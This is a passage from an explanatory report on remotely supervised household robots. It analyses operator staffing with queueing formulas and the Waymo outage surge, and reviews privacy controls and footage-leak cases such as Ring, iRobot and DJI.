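This operator is always busy, and the schedule works only if no two robots need help at once. In practice, requests bunch together. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, queueing theory predicts that the operator will be idle about 17% of the time, when no robot needs help, but that a robot that asks for help will wait 4 minutes on average. Even with five robots, the average wait is about a minute. A company should therefore treat fan-out as an upper limit and plan for far fewer robots.

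Mary Cummings, who led the four-hour drone experiment, and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the formula in 2008. They counted the time a vehicle spends in the queue, the time the operator takes to get reoriented, and the time that passes before the operator realizes the vehicle needs attention. In simplified form:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits one minute in the queue and sits stopped for another minute before the operator notices, the limit is 18 / 4 + 1 = 5.5, rounded down to five robots. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations of uncrewed aircraft, including waiting time cut the predicted number of vehicles per operator by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators lost track of the situation.

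Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. A company might measure it as the time between a robot's requests for help, but a robot that doesn't detect its own mistakes makes few requests. It could put dirty plates away for an hour and still appear to need little supervision, so the company would calculate too high a fan-out.

The formula also assumes that nobody needs to watch a robot during its neglect time, which is true only of on-call assistance. Under monitored autonomy, an operator with several robots has to divide their attention between screens. Suppose they look at each screen for 3 seconds in turn. With two robots, one may turn toward a staircase just after the operator looks away. The operator looks back 3 seconds later and needs another 1.6 to 2.1 seconds to stop the robot, a total of 4.6 to 5.1 seconds, while the longest time budget for a staircase is 5 seconds. For a robot carrying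 a plastic bowl to a stove, a 10-second budget allows three robots if the operator never gets distracted.

### Sharing operators across a fleet

A company serving many homes can let any free operator answer any robot. Suppose it has 100 robots, each needing 2 minutes of help every 20 minutes on average. That is 200 minutes of work every 20 minutes, enough to fill the time of 10 operators. But 10 operators are not enough, because they cannot use idle time to answer requests that have not yet arrived.

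The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang solved the same problem for telephone exchanges in 1917, and call centers still use the result, known as the Erlang C formula. It gives the chance that every operator is busy when a request arrives:

C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

Here c is the number of operators and a is the workload, measured as the number of operators it would keep constantly busy. The exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one. The chance that a request waits longer than a time t is then:

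P(wait > t) = C × e^(−(c − a)t/s)

where s is the average length of a call. With a = 10, c = 12 and s = 120 seconds, C is 0.45. The chance of waiting more than 10 seconds is 0.45 × e^(−2 × 10/120), or about 38%.

| Operators at their desks | Share of time each is busy | Requests that wait over 10 s | Requests that wait over 1 min | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 63% | 41% | 82 s |
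| 12 | 83% | 38% | 17% | 27 s |
| 13 | 77% | 22% | 6% | 11 s |
| 15 | 67% | 7% | 1% | 2 s |

Adding a twelfth operator reduces the average wait by two-thirds. With 15, almost every robot gets an answer immediately, but each operator spends a third of their time without a call, which a cost-conscious manager may see as waste. After the wait, an operator needs about 15 more seconds to understand the scene.

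The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, that most calls are short but a few are long, and that no robot cancels its request while waiting. It also assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue becomes. In a real fleet, waiting robots send no new requests, so the queue is a little shorter. Allowing for this lowers the share of requests waiting over 10 seconds from 38% to about 30% with 12 operators, and from 7% to 5% with 15.

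A shared pool works much better than fixed groups. If each of the 12 operators had eight robots of their own, the same calculation shows that about 62% of requests would wait over 10 seconds, and the average wait would be 2.5 minutes. In the shared pool, the average would be about 15 seconds, even though the pool serves four more robots. With fixed groups, one operator can have three robots waiting while another has none.

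In a pool, however, operators often connect to homes they have never seen. If that adds 30 seconds to each call, the 100 robots create enough work for 12.2 operators, and a team of 12 can no longer keep up. A company could reduce this problem by dividing its fleet among a few large teams, so that operators see the same homes more often, and sending a call to another team only when everyone on the assigned team is busy.

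The table also includes only operators who are at their desks. In early 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how their remote staff work. May Mobility replied that it gives its staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch (Aurora et al., 2026). At that rate, keeping 15 desks occupied takes 18 people.

### When many robots need help at once

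Requests from different homes often share a cause. When an internet outage ends, every robot that paused during it may ask for help in the same minute. A faulty software update can make a whole fleet misjudge the same kind of dishwasher latch. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoids that share information, lists the spread of unsafe knowledge across a fleet among the risks of connecting them.

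The same problem occurs every evening at dinner. If the 100 robots need help twice as often while they clear tables, they create enough work to occupy 20 operators. A team of 15 would fall further behind until so many robots were waiting that new requests slowed down. The Erlang C formula cannot give an average wait for this case because it works only when there are more operators than the workload would occupy.

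Adding operators does little to shorten waits during a sudden surge in calls. If all 100 robots request help at once and each call takes 2 minutes, the last robot waits 16 minutes with 12 operators and 12 minutes with 15.

Waymo's driverless cars had such a surge on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a remote worker's confirmation that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. The cars' connection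 to remote staff may therefore have weakened during the spike in requests.

The city's transport agency later published some of Waymo's figures in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, an average of nearly two per car. The car eventually drove on after 96% of these stops. The agency assumes that people may have had to retrieve the car after the others, as many as 64. These numbers do not show how many stops resulted from slow answers. In its own filing, Waymo cautioned that without an expert review of each stop, it could not always tell whether the car had needed remote help to proceed.

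Waymo's hotline for emergency services also failed. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had delayed answers on the hotline too. A home robot company should therefore have separate staff for its emergency line, because a parent may call about a robot blocking a bedroom door when every operator is busy.

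Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo suspended it at 5:55 p.m., almost three hours after the dispatchers' first calls.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. A request from one car at one broken signal took little of the operators' time, but requests from hundreds of cars at once used up time that other cars needed. Before adding a rule such as "ask before opening an unfamiliar drawer," a home service should calculate how much operator time it would take if every robot followed it in the same hour.

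In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo product director explains that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at traffic lights without power don't need to contact remote staff. This works because cars should behave the same way at most of these lights. A home service could tell all its robots to put down what they are holding and sit, but this would be wrong for a robot that has just turned on a tap, because the water would keep running.

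A better approach for homes is to limit the number of robots that could need help. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. A home service could likewise stop robots from starting difficult chores when few operators are free. It could also stagger dishwashing across customers and test each software update on a few robots first.

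### Choosing which robot gets help first

Suppose one operator is free and two requests are waiting. The older one is from a robot that cannot fold a sweater, which will take the operator 3 minutes to resolve. The newer one is from a robot that has left a tap running, and the sink will overflow in 90 seconds. The operator needs 15 seconds to understand the scene, and the robot needs another 46 to walk back and position its hand, so the operator has to start within half a minute. If the company answers requests in order of arrival, the operator will still be working on the sweater when the sink overflows.

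*Fleet-DAgger* (2022), from a robotics laboratory at Berkeley, studies how to divide a few operators' attention among many robots that also learn from each correction. The software regularly gives each robot a priority score and assigns operators to the robots with the highest scores. One version bases the score on whether the robot has already broken a rule of the task, how uncertain its controller is, and how likely it is to fail. An operator stays with each assigned robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. The study also measured return on human effort, which compares the fleet's performance on its tasks with the amount of human action required. In simulations with 100 robots, the best method's return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives.

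That measure suits a warehouse, but in a home it could give the wrong robot priority. A robot struggling with a sweater would score highly because its controller is uncertain and it is likely to fail, while a robot that has confidently left the tap running might not score at all. A home service should rank requests by how soon waiting would cause harm, and consider progress on chores only when nobody is at risk.

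Answering urgent requests first can shorten their waits a great deal without extra staff. If 5% of requests to the pool of 12 operators are urgent and go to the front of the queue, the share of urgent requests waiting over 10 seconds falls from 38% to about 17%, and the share waiting over a minute falls from 17% to about 0.1%. An urgent request may still have to wait for an operator to finish a call, but when all 12 are busy, one finishes every 10 seconds on average. The other requests wait only slightly longer. If operators can also interrupt non-urgent calls, urgent requests hardly need to wait at all.

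The benefit depends on identifying urgent requests correctly. A robot can report that it is holding a hot pan or that a person is nearby, but it may be wrong, so a request from the resident's pause button should count as urgent whatever the robot reports. A company should also avoid marking too many requests as urgent. If half of all requests go to the front of the queue, the share of urgent requests waiting over 10 seconds rises from about 17% to 25%, and the average wait for the other requests rises from about 28 seconds to 46.

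The order in which an operator frees robots can also matter when they block each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that during the power cut, some Waymo cars were blocking others, so some had to move before others could. Two cleaning robots in a narrow hallway could also block each other, and an operator who sees only one may keep trying to free the wrong one.

### Ratios in services and experiments

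Tau's ratio of one operator per robot is common in other high-risk work. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that each robot in a critical mission typically has its own operator or team, although much research assumes one person for many robots.

Kenan and colleagues also tested eight pairs of people in a simulated nuclear accident, with each person controlling one robot. Pairs with a shared display finished in an average of 293 seconds when they sat together and 352 seconds when they were apart. Tau usually sends two robots to a home, so it would be better to seat their operators side by side.

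The Shanghai laboratory system described by Zhai and colleagues had six robots per person, but one of its two operators was in the room with the robots, so the ratio is weak evidence about a fully remote service.

A more optimistic figure comes from Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, a study of robot arms that learn difficult tasks partly by doing easier ones backward. For example, an arm learns to put a disk on a rod from recordings of taking it off. The arms reset their own experiments, and a person steps in only when a reset fails. Over a whole run, this took between 21 and 45 seconds of the person's time, depending on the task. The team estimated how busy one operator would be with N such robots:

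operator's load = N × time spent helping / time the robot runs by itself

| Task | Robot runs by itself | Person helps | Load with ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 8.5% |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 22.3% |
| Computer mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 30.8% |

The fan-out formula would give 33 robots per operator for the test tube and 118 for the disk, based on these figures. But the figures come from runs with one robot at a time, and Qiao and colleagues note that an average load does not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times. More importantly, the operator had little to do because nobody helped when the arm failed at the difficult task, as it still did in 30% of the final trials. The researchers could use these failures for training, but a household would want someone to complete the task.

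In 2025, the news outlet Rest of World described a service with a much higher ratio. Workers in Manila supervise robots, built by the Tokyo company Telexistence, that restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, which summarizes the Rest of World report, puts the ratio at up to 50 robots per operator. When a robot drops a can, the operator puts on a headset and helps the robot pick it up. According to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, about 60 people do this work and intervene about 4% of the time.

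These figures are hard to reconcile if 4% means a share of the robots' working time, because 50 robots would then need two people's constant attention and one operator could handle at most 25. The 4% may instead be a share of the cans, which would take much less time. Judging by the number of staff, the average also seems to be below 50 robots per operator. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* quotes the report as saying that the robots work in over 300 stores and are monitored around the clock. Sixty people working 40 hours a week can keep about 14 desks occupied at all times. With one robot per store, each operator would monitor about 21 robots on average, though the number may rise to 50 during quiet hours.

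Waymo's figures look similar. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The company sent the same numbers to Markey. The working ratio is probably lower, since some cars are always parked or charging, but Waymo treats the actual ratio as confidential. The 70 agents also include staff who deal with collisions and the police.

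*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so it is not possible to work out how often the cars need help. The published numbers do set an upper limit on the average time agents could spend on each trip. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, and the cars make about 400,000 paid trips in that time. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of only 1.8 minutes on each trip.

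### Why those ratios do not fit homes

Waymo's agents usually answer questions within seconds, while the car continues to drive itself. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. A home robot's operator often has to steer the robot, which takes minutes, and a robot that was pushing a glass against a cupboard door and stopped should not resume until the operator answers. If calls last 2 minutes instead of 10 seconds, the same number of requests creates twelve times as much work for operators.

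The shop robots' work is easier than a housekeeping robot's. They handle similar containers on similar shelves in the back rooms of stores, where children are unlikely to be. An operator who connects to one knows roughly what the scene will look like. In a home, the operator may find an unfamiliar latch, a dog or a visiting grandparent.

Homes differ most from shops and roads in what can happen while a robot waits for an operator. A shop robot that has dropped a can does no harm by standing still. A driverless vehicle can usually pull over, and Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody answers a request. A home robot can stop safely while holding a towel, but not while a tap is running or while it is supporting a heavy drawer above a child's hand.

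Home services could apply Aurora's requirement to each chore separately. If the robot can safely wait indefinitely, as it can when folding laundry, a high ratio of robots to operators only makes the chore take longer. If waiting could cause harm, the service needs an operator who is already watching only that robot, or it should leave the chore to the household.

### What supervision costs

Companies have a strong financial reason to increase the number of robots per operator. If an operator costs $25 an hour, including taxes and equipment, supervision costs $25 per robot per hour when the operator supervises one robot, and $5 when the operator supervises five. The table includes the Waymo ratio only for comparison.

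| Robots per operator | Operator cost per robot-hour |
|---|---|
| 1 (as at Tau) | $25.00 |
| 6.7 (15 operators for 100 robots) | $3.75 |
| 8.3 (12 operators for 100 robots) | $3.00 |
| 43 (as at Waymo) | $0.58 |

At one operator per robot, this cost would take up most of the $30 an hour that Tau charges. If that fee covers two robots, Tau would spend $50 on operators for every $30 it earned, before paying for the robots or their transport. PYMNTS reports that Tau has no stated plan to phase out its operators, though it hopes to train software that can eventually work without them. At these prices, Tau would struggle to keep its present ratio for long without other income or investors' money.

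Most of the saving comes from no longer giving each robot its own operator. For 100 robots, going from 15 operators to 12 saves only another 75 cents per robot-hour, while the share of requests waiting over 10 seconds rises from 7% to 38%. A household that uses its robot for two hours a day would pay about $45 a month to keep the three extra operators. But if the robots each run ten hours a day, the company would save about $274,000 a year by cutting those operators, and customers may not notice the longer waits until something goes wrong. A buyer should ask what share of urgent requests the company answers within 10 seconds during its busiest hour, since a daily average would hide the problem.

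Hiring operators where wages are lower also saves money. The workers in Manila earn between $250 and $315 a month, according to Slashdot's summary, which is less than $2 an hour for a 40-hour week. Before overheads, giving each robot its own operator at that wage would cost less than sharing one $25-an-hour operator among ten robots. The distance adds little delay. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its staff abroad and 150 for those in the United States. Lower wages could therefore make closer supervision affordable, but the shop robots' owners appear to have used them to cut costs while also having each operator supervise dozens of robots.

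A company can also vary the ratio by task. Suppose a robot spends a tenth of its working time on dangerous tasks, such as carrying things near a stove, with an operator watching only that robot, and the rest on tasks where it can safely wait for one of the 15 shared operators. The average cost is 0.1 × $25 + 0.9 × $3.75, or about $5.90 per robot-hour. That is less than a quarter of the cost of constant one-to-one supervision, but the company has to stagger the dangerous tasks so that they don't all begin at busy times such as dinnertime.

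## Limiting what operators can see and do in the home

An operator who watches a robot closely enough to stop it beside a stove also sees who is in the kitchen, what they are wearing and the bank statement on the counter. A company can make the robot less intrusive by blurring the picture, closing off rooms or switching off the microphones. But the operator may then miss a person lying on the floor or a parent shouting for the robot to stop.

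Hiding text from an operator endangers nobody, because the operator can do tasks such as wiping a counter without reading the mail on it. Hiding people is riskier, because the operator, whose job is to protect them, can't do so without seeing them.

### Doing chores with an obscured picture

Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, tested how much of the picture an operator can do without. They began by asking 50 people what would worry them about a remotely operated robot in their home. Before the survey had mentioned privacy, 44% raised it, and 36% raised harm to people or property. Respondents worried more about bedrooms and bathrooms than about kitchens and living rooms, and more about bank statements than about jewelry. Since text reveals much of the most sensitive information, the team looked for filters that would make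 it unreadable:

- a blur just strong enough to make most text illegible
- an edge filter that left only outlines
- a "superpixel" filter that merged neighboring pixels of similar color into flat patches, which removed fine detail but kept the boundaries of objects
- the same patches with their colors shifted, to disguise familiar brands and packaging

In a second survey, 47 people looked at nine objects, including a credit card, a pregnancy test and some keys, through each filter. They were most comfortable with the two superpixel versions. If it led to better work, 59% said they would show operators clearer images in some cases, for example if certain rooms stayed hidden or the operator asked first. Another 19% agreed without conditions, and 16% refused.

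The team then had 18 people control a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, from behind a barrier. The participants had four minutes to put three objects into a box on a table. Each person used three views, in varying order.

| View | Camera picture | 3D picture |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unfiltered | Everything the depth sensor recorded |
| Obscured | Color-shifted patches, with anything too close to the camera blacked out | Only the objects on the table, without their colors |
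| Box | Plain boxes in place of the objects | The same plain boxes |

After the chore, participants took a quiz on what they had seen, such as whether there was medication or political literature on the table. They then used the robot only to spy and took the quiz again.

People put about as many objects in the box with the obscured view as with the clean one. They rated the obscured view 0.67 points lower for ease of use but 2.06 points better for privacy. Their quiz scores doubled when they spied through the clean view, because they could push objects around to expose the labels or lift them to the camera. Spying through the other two views did not significantly raise their scores. The box view was hard to use at first, but people improved greatly with practice.

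The experiment is good evidence that an operator can tidy a table without reading what is on it, but not that the operator would notice a danger. The team did not measure how often the robot accidentally hit or disturbed things, and a test with 18 people could miss a modest drop in performance. The filters also removed much of what an operator would need in an emergency. For example, the box view would not have shown a child standing beside the table.

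In *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems*, Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues (2015) altered video from a robot exploring an office. This reduced privacy violations, and in a second study it did not make remote users any worse at their tasks.

Newer methods hide selected objects and leave the rest of the picture clear. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes one that conceals whatever the user has listed as sensitive. In one demonstration, the method guaranteed an 81% probability of keeping those objects hidden throughout the robot's operation. The remaining risk of up to 19% matters because an operator could read a card number from a single clear frame.

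A company could also keep the pictures on the robot and send out only the information a task requires, such as a map of the free floor space. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) tested this in 120 simulated indoor scenes, with software rather than people using the information. Three kinds of map worked equally well for navigation, but an attacker with a slightly altered copy of a map could match it to the right scene 53% of the time with one kind and 97% with another. Simplifying the shapes of obstacles lowered an attacker's score for guessing what the objects were from 0.70 to 0.56, but it also lowered the score for predicting collisions from 1.00 to 0.95. Even that small drop matters for an arm working near people.

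### How residents regard the person behind the robot

Removing the operator would not necessarily make residents feel more in control. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of a household robot: one that ran the manufacturer's program autonomously, one that learned from the user's demonstrations, one steered remotely by a professional, and one steered by the user. In the team's statistical model, sense of control on a five-point scale was about 2.0 points lower with the professionally steered robot than with the user-steered one, about 1.9 points lower with the fully autonomous robot, and about 0.9 points lower with the robot the user had taught.

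These participants were aged 18 to 34, mostly women, and none used the robots, so the exact numbers mean little. But the pattern makes sense, because a resident has no more say over a manufacturer's software than over an operator. Letting residents set rules for the robot may therefore reassure them more than a promise of full autonomy.

Participants in *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (2025) liked a fetching robot best when it worked autonomously but ranked it more secure when a remote operator was involved. They may have seen the operator as a safeguard but also a stranger. In a readers' poll in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 39% of 870 respondents called a robot that learns from data in their home an awful breach of privacy, while 47% were unsure about the data but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome.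 The poll was open to anyone who followed TechRadar on WhatsApp, so it is a poor guide to what customers in general think.

Butler and colleagues found that people worried more about a credit card or a messy room when they saw a picture of it than when they only read about it. A company should therefore show customers the robot's view of their own kitchen before asking them to choose privacy settings.

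### How private footage has escaped

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission charged Ring, Amazon's home camera company, with letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. One employee viewed thousands of recordings of women over several months, some from bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague found out. The recordings showed at least 81 women, according to Gizmodo Australia's report on the complaint. Ring later restricted access, but it could not determine how many other employees had spied on customers, because it had not monitored who watched which videos. Outsiders also broke into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers, and some used the cameras' speakers to threaten people, including children.

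Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. In a statement to PYMNTS, it denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems years before the inquiry began (*Amazon’s Ring and FTC Settle Charges of Privacy Violations*). The FTC later sent customers 117,044 refunds of about $48 each. A robot would give a prying employee more opportunities than a fixed camera, since the employee could move it into a bedroom or use it to open a drawer.

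Footage can also leak long after a robot has finished its work. In 2020, workers in Venezuela labeled images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum to train software for its maker, iRobot. They shared at least 15 of the images in social media groups, including pictures of a child and of a woman on the toilet. The leak became public in 2022. iRobot said the images came from paid testers and employees who had signed consent agreements, and it ended its contract with the labeling company. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) found that the agreements testers had shared with the magazine did not explicitly mention that other people would look at their images. Screening remote operators would not have prevented this leak, because no operator was involved.

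A more recent failure exposed live video. In February 2026, a software engineer trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a game controller found that the company's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and obtained floor plans of strangers' homes (Lichtenberg, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, 2026). He reported the flaw, and DJI has reportedly fixed it (Semafor, *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers*, 2026). A similar flaw affecting humanoid robots could also let an intruder move their arms.

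### Controls and what they cost

#### Approving sessions and setting hours

Requiring the owner's approval for each session stops an operator from connecting unnoticed, but it delays help. If the owner takes 30 seconds to find their phone and approve the request, and the operator takes another 15 to understand the scene, help begins after 45 seconds. That is fast enough for a sink that will overflow in two minutes, but only if the owner answers. A company can reduce the danger by letting an operator who receives an alert stop the robot immediately, without seeing the room, and then wait for approval to look through its cameras.

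Time windows limit when operators can connect, so an owner can keep them out at bath time or during a private dinner. While operators are locked out, the robot should do only the chores it can safely do unsupervised. The software should enforce this, since an owner who blocks the evening for privacy may forget that the robot usually loads the dishwasher then.

#### Closing rooms

No-go rooms keep the robot away from beds and bathtubs, but its cameras may still see in through an open door, so the software also needs to black out whatever lies beyond the doorway. The main safety drawback is that the operator cannot check on a child who is crying in a no-go room. Such a room may also be the only place where the robot can get out of someone's way in a narrow hallway. Letting the robot enter with the operator's video switched off would be safer than making it block the hallway.

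#### Muting the microphones

Muting the operator's audio feed keeps private conversations from the operator, but it also blocks the sounds of smoke alarms, breaking glass and running water. Software on the robot could detect a few of these sounds, or a shout of "stop," and send the operator a written alert without any audio. The robot could also stop at the shout without waiting for the operator.

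#### Showing that someone is connected

The light that shows who is in control of the robot should also come on when an operator is only watching, so that residents can get dressed, put away a letter or stop the session. Amazon says its home robot Astro has a light on top of its periscope that turns green whenever video is streaming to the cloud. Someone in the next room cannot see a light, so a robot should also make a sound when an operator connects. It should give the same signals when the owner connects, because NEO's owner can steer it from anywhere, and a partner or roommate has as much reason to know about that as about a 1X employee connecting.

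A parent who sees the light showing that an operator is connected may leave a toddler in the kitchen, trusting the operator to watch the child. The company should tell families plainly that operators are not there to look after children.

#### Limiting speed and tools

Limits on speed, force and tools reduce the harm that a careless operator or an intruder can do. They should run on the robot, so that no remote command can lift them. Blocking the robot from opening purses, mail and medicine drawers would also prevent much snooping. These limits also leave the operator fewer ways to help in an emergency. For example, a robot that may not handle hot things cannot take a burning pan off the stove, so the operator has to warn someone at home or call for help.

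#### Screening operators and securing the room

Tau's background-checked operators work in its own facility, and The Gadgeteer reports that the live video reaches only an operator station there. This keeps the operator's family and friends from seeing the screen, and banning phones in the room would make it harder to photograph. However, a background check can reveal only past behavior. A single building is also vulnerable to power cuts, and the company cannot quickly add home-based staff when requests surge. A second secured site would reduce both problems.

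#### Logging access

An access log records who watched which home, when and why. Logs mainly deter misuse, and only if somebody reviews them. In the Ring case, even a simple check for employees who opened an unusual number of videos could have exposed the snooping much earlier. Customers should be able to see the entries for their own home, including any later viewing of recordings. Logging need not delay operators in an emergency if they can connect first and give the reason afterwards.

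### When blurring hides a person on the floor

Accounts differ on how much of a person 1X's NEO robot would hide from its operator when a household turns on blurring. 1X promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video, while The Jerusalem Post describes a blur over whole figures, so that the operator cannot see them. If an older resident fell beside the sofa while an operator was using the robot to clear the coffee table, the operator could still see someone on the floor if only the face were blurred, but might mistake a fully blurred body for a person crouching to pick something up.

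A robot that blurs people in its video can still report a fall if the blurring happens on the robot, just before it sends the video out. Its software can then find people in the sharp picture and check their posture before blurring them. If the robot sends an alert such as "person on the floor, not moving," the operator learns about the fall without seeing the person.

Anyone the blurring software fails to find stays visible to the operator. The operator may miss a fall, however, if the software blurs a person but does not recognize that they have fallen. If the software finds 95% of fallen people and recognizes the fall in 90% of those cases, it would hide 9.5% of falls without reporting them (0.95 × 0.10). Without a fall detector, it would hide 95%. A company should therefore not offer full-body blurring without a fall detector. The company could also replace each person with a plain outline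 showing the position of the head and limbs, so that the operator can judge posture too.

When the detector finds a fall, the robot should stop and ask aloud whether the person needs help. If the person doesn't answer within 20 seconds, the software could remove the blur and alert the operator. This delay is acceptable because help will take minutes to arrive. But a robot with its microphones off cannot hear a spoken reply, so the resident needs to be able to answer by raising a hand or tapping a phone, or the robot has to recognize a few words without transmitting audio.

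People also lie on the floor to stretch or play with children. If someone does this in front of the robot twice a day, the detector mistakes it for a fall half the time, and the resident misses one in ten of the robot's questions, an operator will see an unblurred picture about three times a month. Many households would probably accept this if the robot announced it each time. Someone who lives alone and is prone to falls might want the blur to lift at once, while a family with small children might prefer a longer wait.

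This covers only falls in front of the robot's cameras. A robot bent over the sink will not detect someone collapsing behind it, so a household that needs a fall alarm should have a separate one.

### What 1X and Tau offer

Of the two companies described at the start, 1X lets the owner restrict the operator through settings, while Tau gives its operator a clear view for the whole visit and keeps the footage. The 1X column relies on press reports of the company's promises, including BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* for the opt-out. The Tau column relies on the company's published policy, as KTVU and The Gadgeteer quote or describe it.

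| | 1X (NEO) | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| When an operator can connect | At times the owner allows, with the owner's approval | Throughout the visit |
| Rooms | Owner can set no-go zones | Bedrooms and bathrooms closed unless the customer opts in; customer can exclude other rooms, areas and objects |
| People in the picture | Owner can have them blurred | Not blurred |
| Recording | Owner can opt out of some data collection and sharing | Compulsory for the whole visit |
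| Storage | No period given in the press reports | Indefinite unless the customer requests deletion |

Tau's rule on rooms is the better default, because a customer who never opens the settings still has a private bedroom. But 1X's rule may be harder to break, because 1X promises that the robot will not be able to enter a no-go zone under remote control. Tau gives its operator a list of excluded areas before the visit, according to KTVU, which works only if the operator is honest and remembers it. Tau could improve its rule by having the software enforce the list.

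Tau's clear picture is safer than a blurred one for the people in the home during a visit. That benefit comes from the live view, so it does not justify keeping the footage indefinitely. Tau could show its operator a clear live picture, keep a recording for a few weeks in case of a complaint, and blur the copy it uses for training. According to its website, Tau does not do this: "There is no separate, sanitized copy." Training on unblurred footage of people might help a future robot avoid them, but this would mostly benefit later customers.

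The terms also let people other than the operator on duty see inside a home. Tau's supervisors and support staff can view footage after a complaint or a safety problem, and its engineers and outside contractors also have access. The labeling contractor has view-only access, but a worker could still photograph the screen. According to The Gadgeteer, staff can access stored video from outside the facility, and Tau has a perpetual license to use the video, even after a customer closes their account.

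A customer's deletion request cannot undo training that has already happened, because Tau cannot remove one visit from a finished model. But the FTC ordered Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from videos Ring had reviewed unlawfully, so a company that trains on footage without proper consent could lose the whole model.

1X's stated privacy protections are better, but a household cannot easily check that an operator really sees a blurred picture. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has acknowledged that some risk of a security breach remains. Gatsby has told its customers less. According to Geekspin, the company has not fully explained what a remote operator can see or whether it stores video.

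### Guests, children and people who work in the home

The person who orders the robot usually agrees to the terms, but its cameras record everyone in the home. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs an anti-surveillance campaign group, told MIT Technology Review that iRobot's agreement relied on one tester to consent for the whole household. Other makers leave it to the owner to get consent. SwitchBot's *AI Hub Privacy Policy* requires users to tell visitors what information its product may collect and to get their consent before using certain functions.

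Few hosts will explain a data policy to their guests, so it is more realistic to put a notice by the front door and give the robot a guest setting that parks it and turns off its cameras. If a guest arrives while an operator is working, the robot could put down what it is holding and wait for the host to decide what it should do next. Guests also need a way to request deletion of footage they appear in, since they may not know which company sent the robot.

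A parent can agree to recording on a young child's behalf, but the footage may still be in a training set when the child is an adult. Companies could reduce this problem by automatically deleting recordings of children, while keeping children visible to the live operator, who most needs to see them.

Carers and cleaners may feel unable to refuse being watched by an operator, because the household pays them. An operator who can see a carer working also sees the person being looked after, who may have dementia and be unable to consent. No operator should be connected while a carer helps someone wash or use the toilet. The robot would have to stay still or leave the room, even though the carer might welcome help with lifting.

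### When operators work in another country

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers video of identifiable people. It places most duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. iRobot's test agreement named iRobot as the controller, which meant it remained responsible for footage that its contractors handled. A home robot company would likewise be the controller and responsible for footage its contractors handled.

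If a European company lets a contractor's staff in Manila watch live video from a home in Madrid, it is sending personal data abroad, even if it stores every recording in Europe. Unless the European Commission has approved the other country's data protection, the company needs a legal safeguard, usually a contract with standard terms. It must also check whether local law would prevent the contractor from following those terms.

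US households have weaker protection. Cahn argued in 2023 that Americans had no equivalent safeguard against companies storing their data abroad, and one American Roomba tester did not know that the images were going overseas. CHOICE's *What your robot vacuum knows about you* reports that the vacuum maker Ecovacs asks for the owner's permission before employees of its affiliates in China look at images of objects the software cannot recognize.

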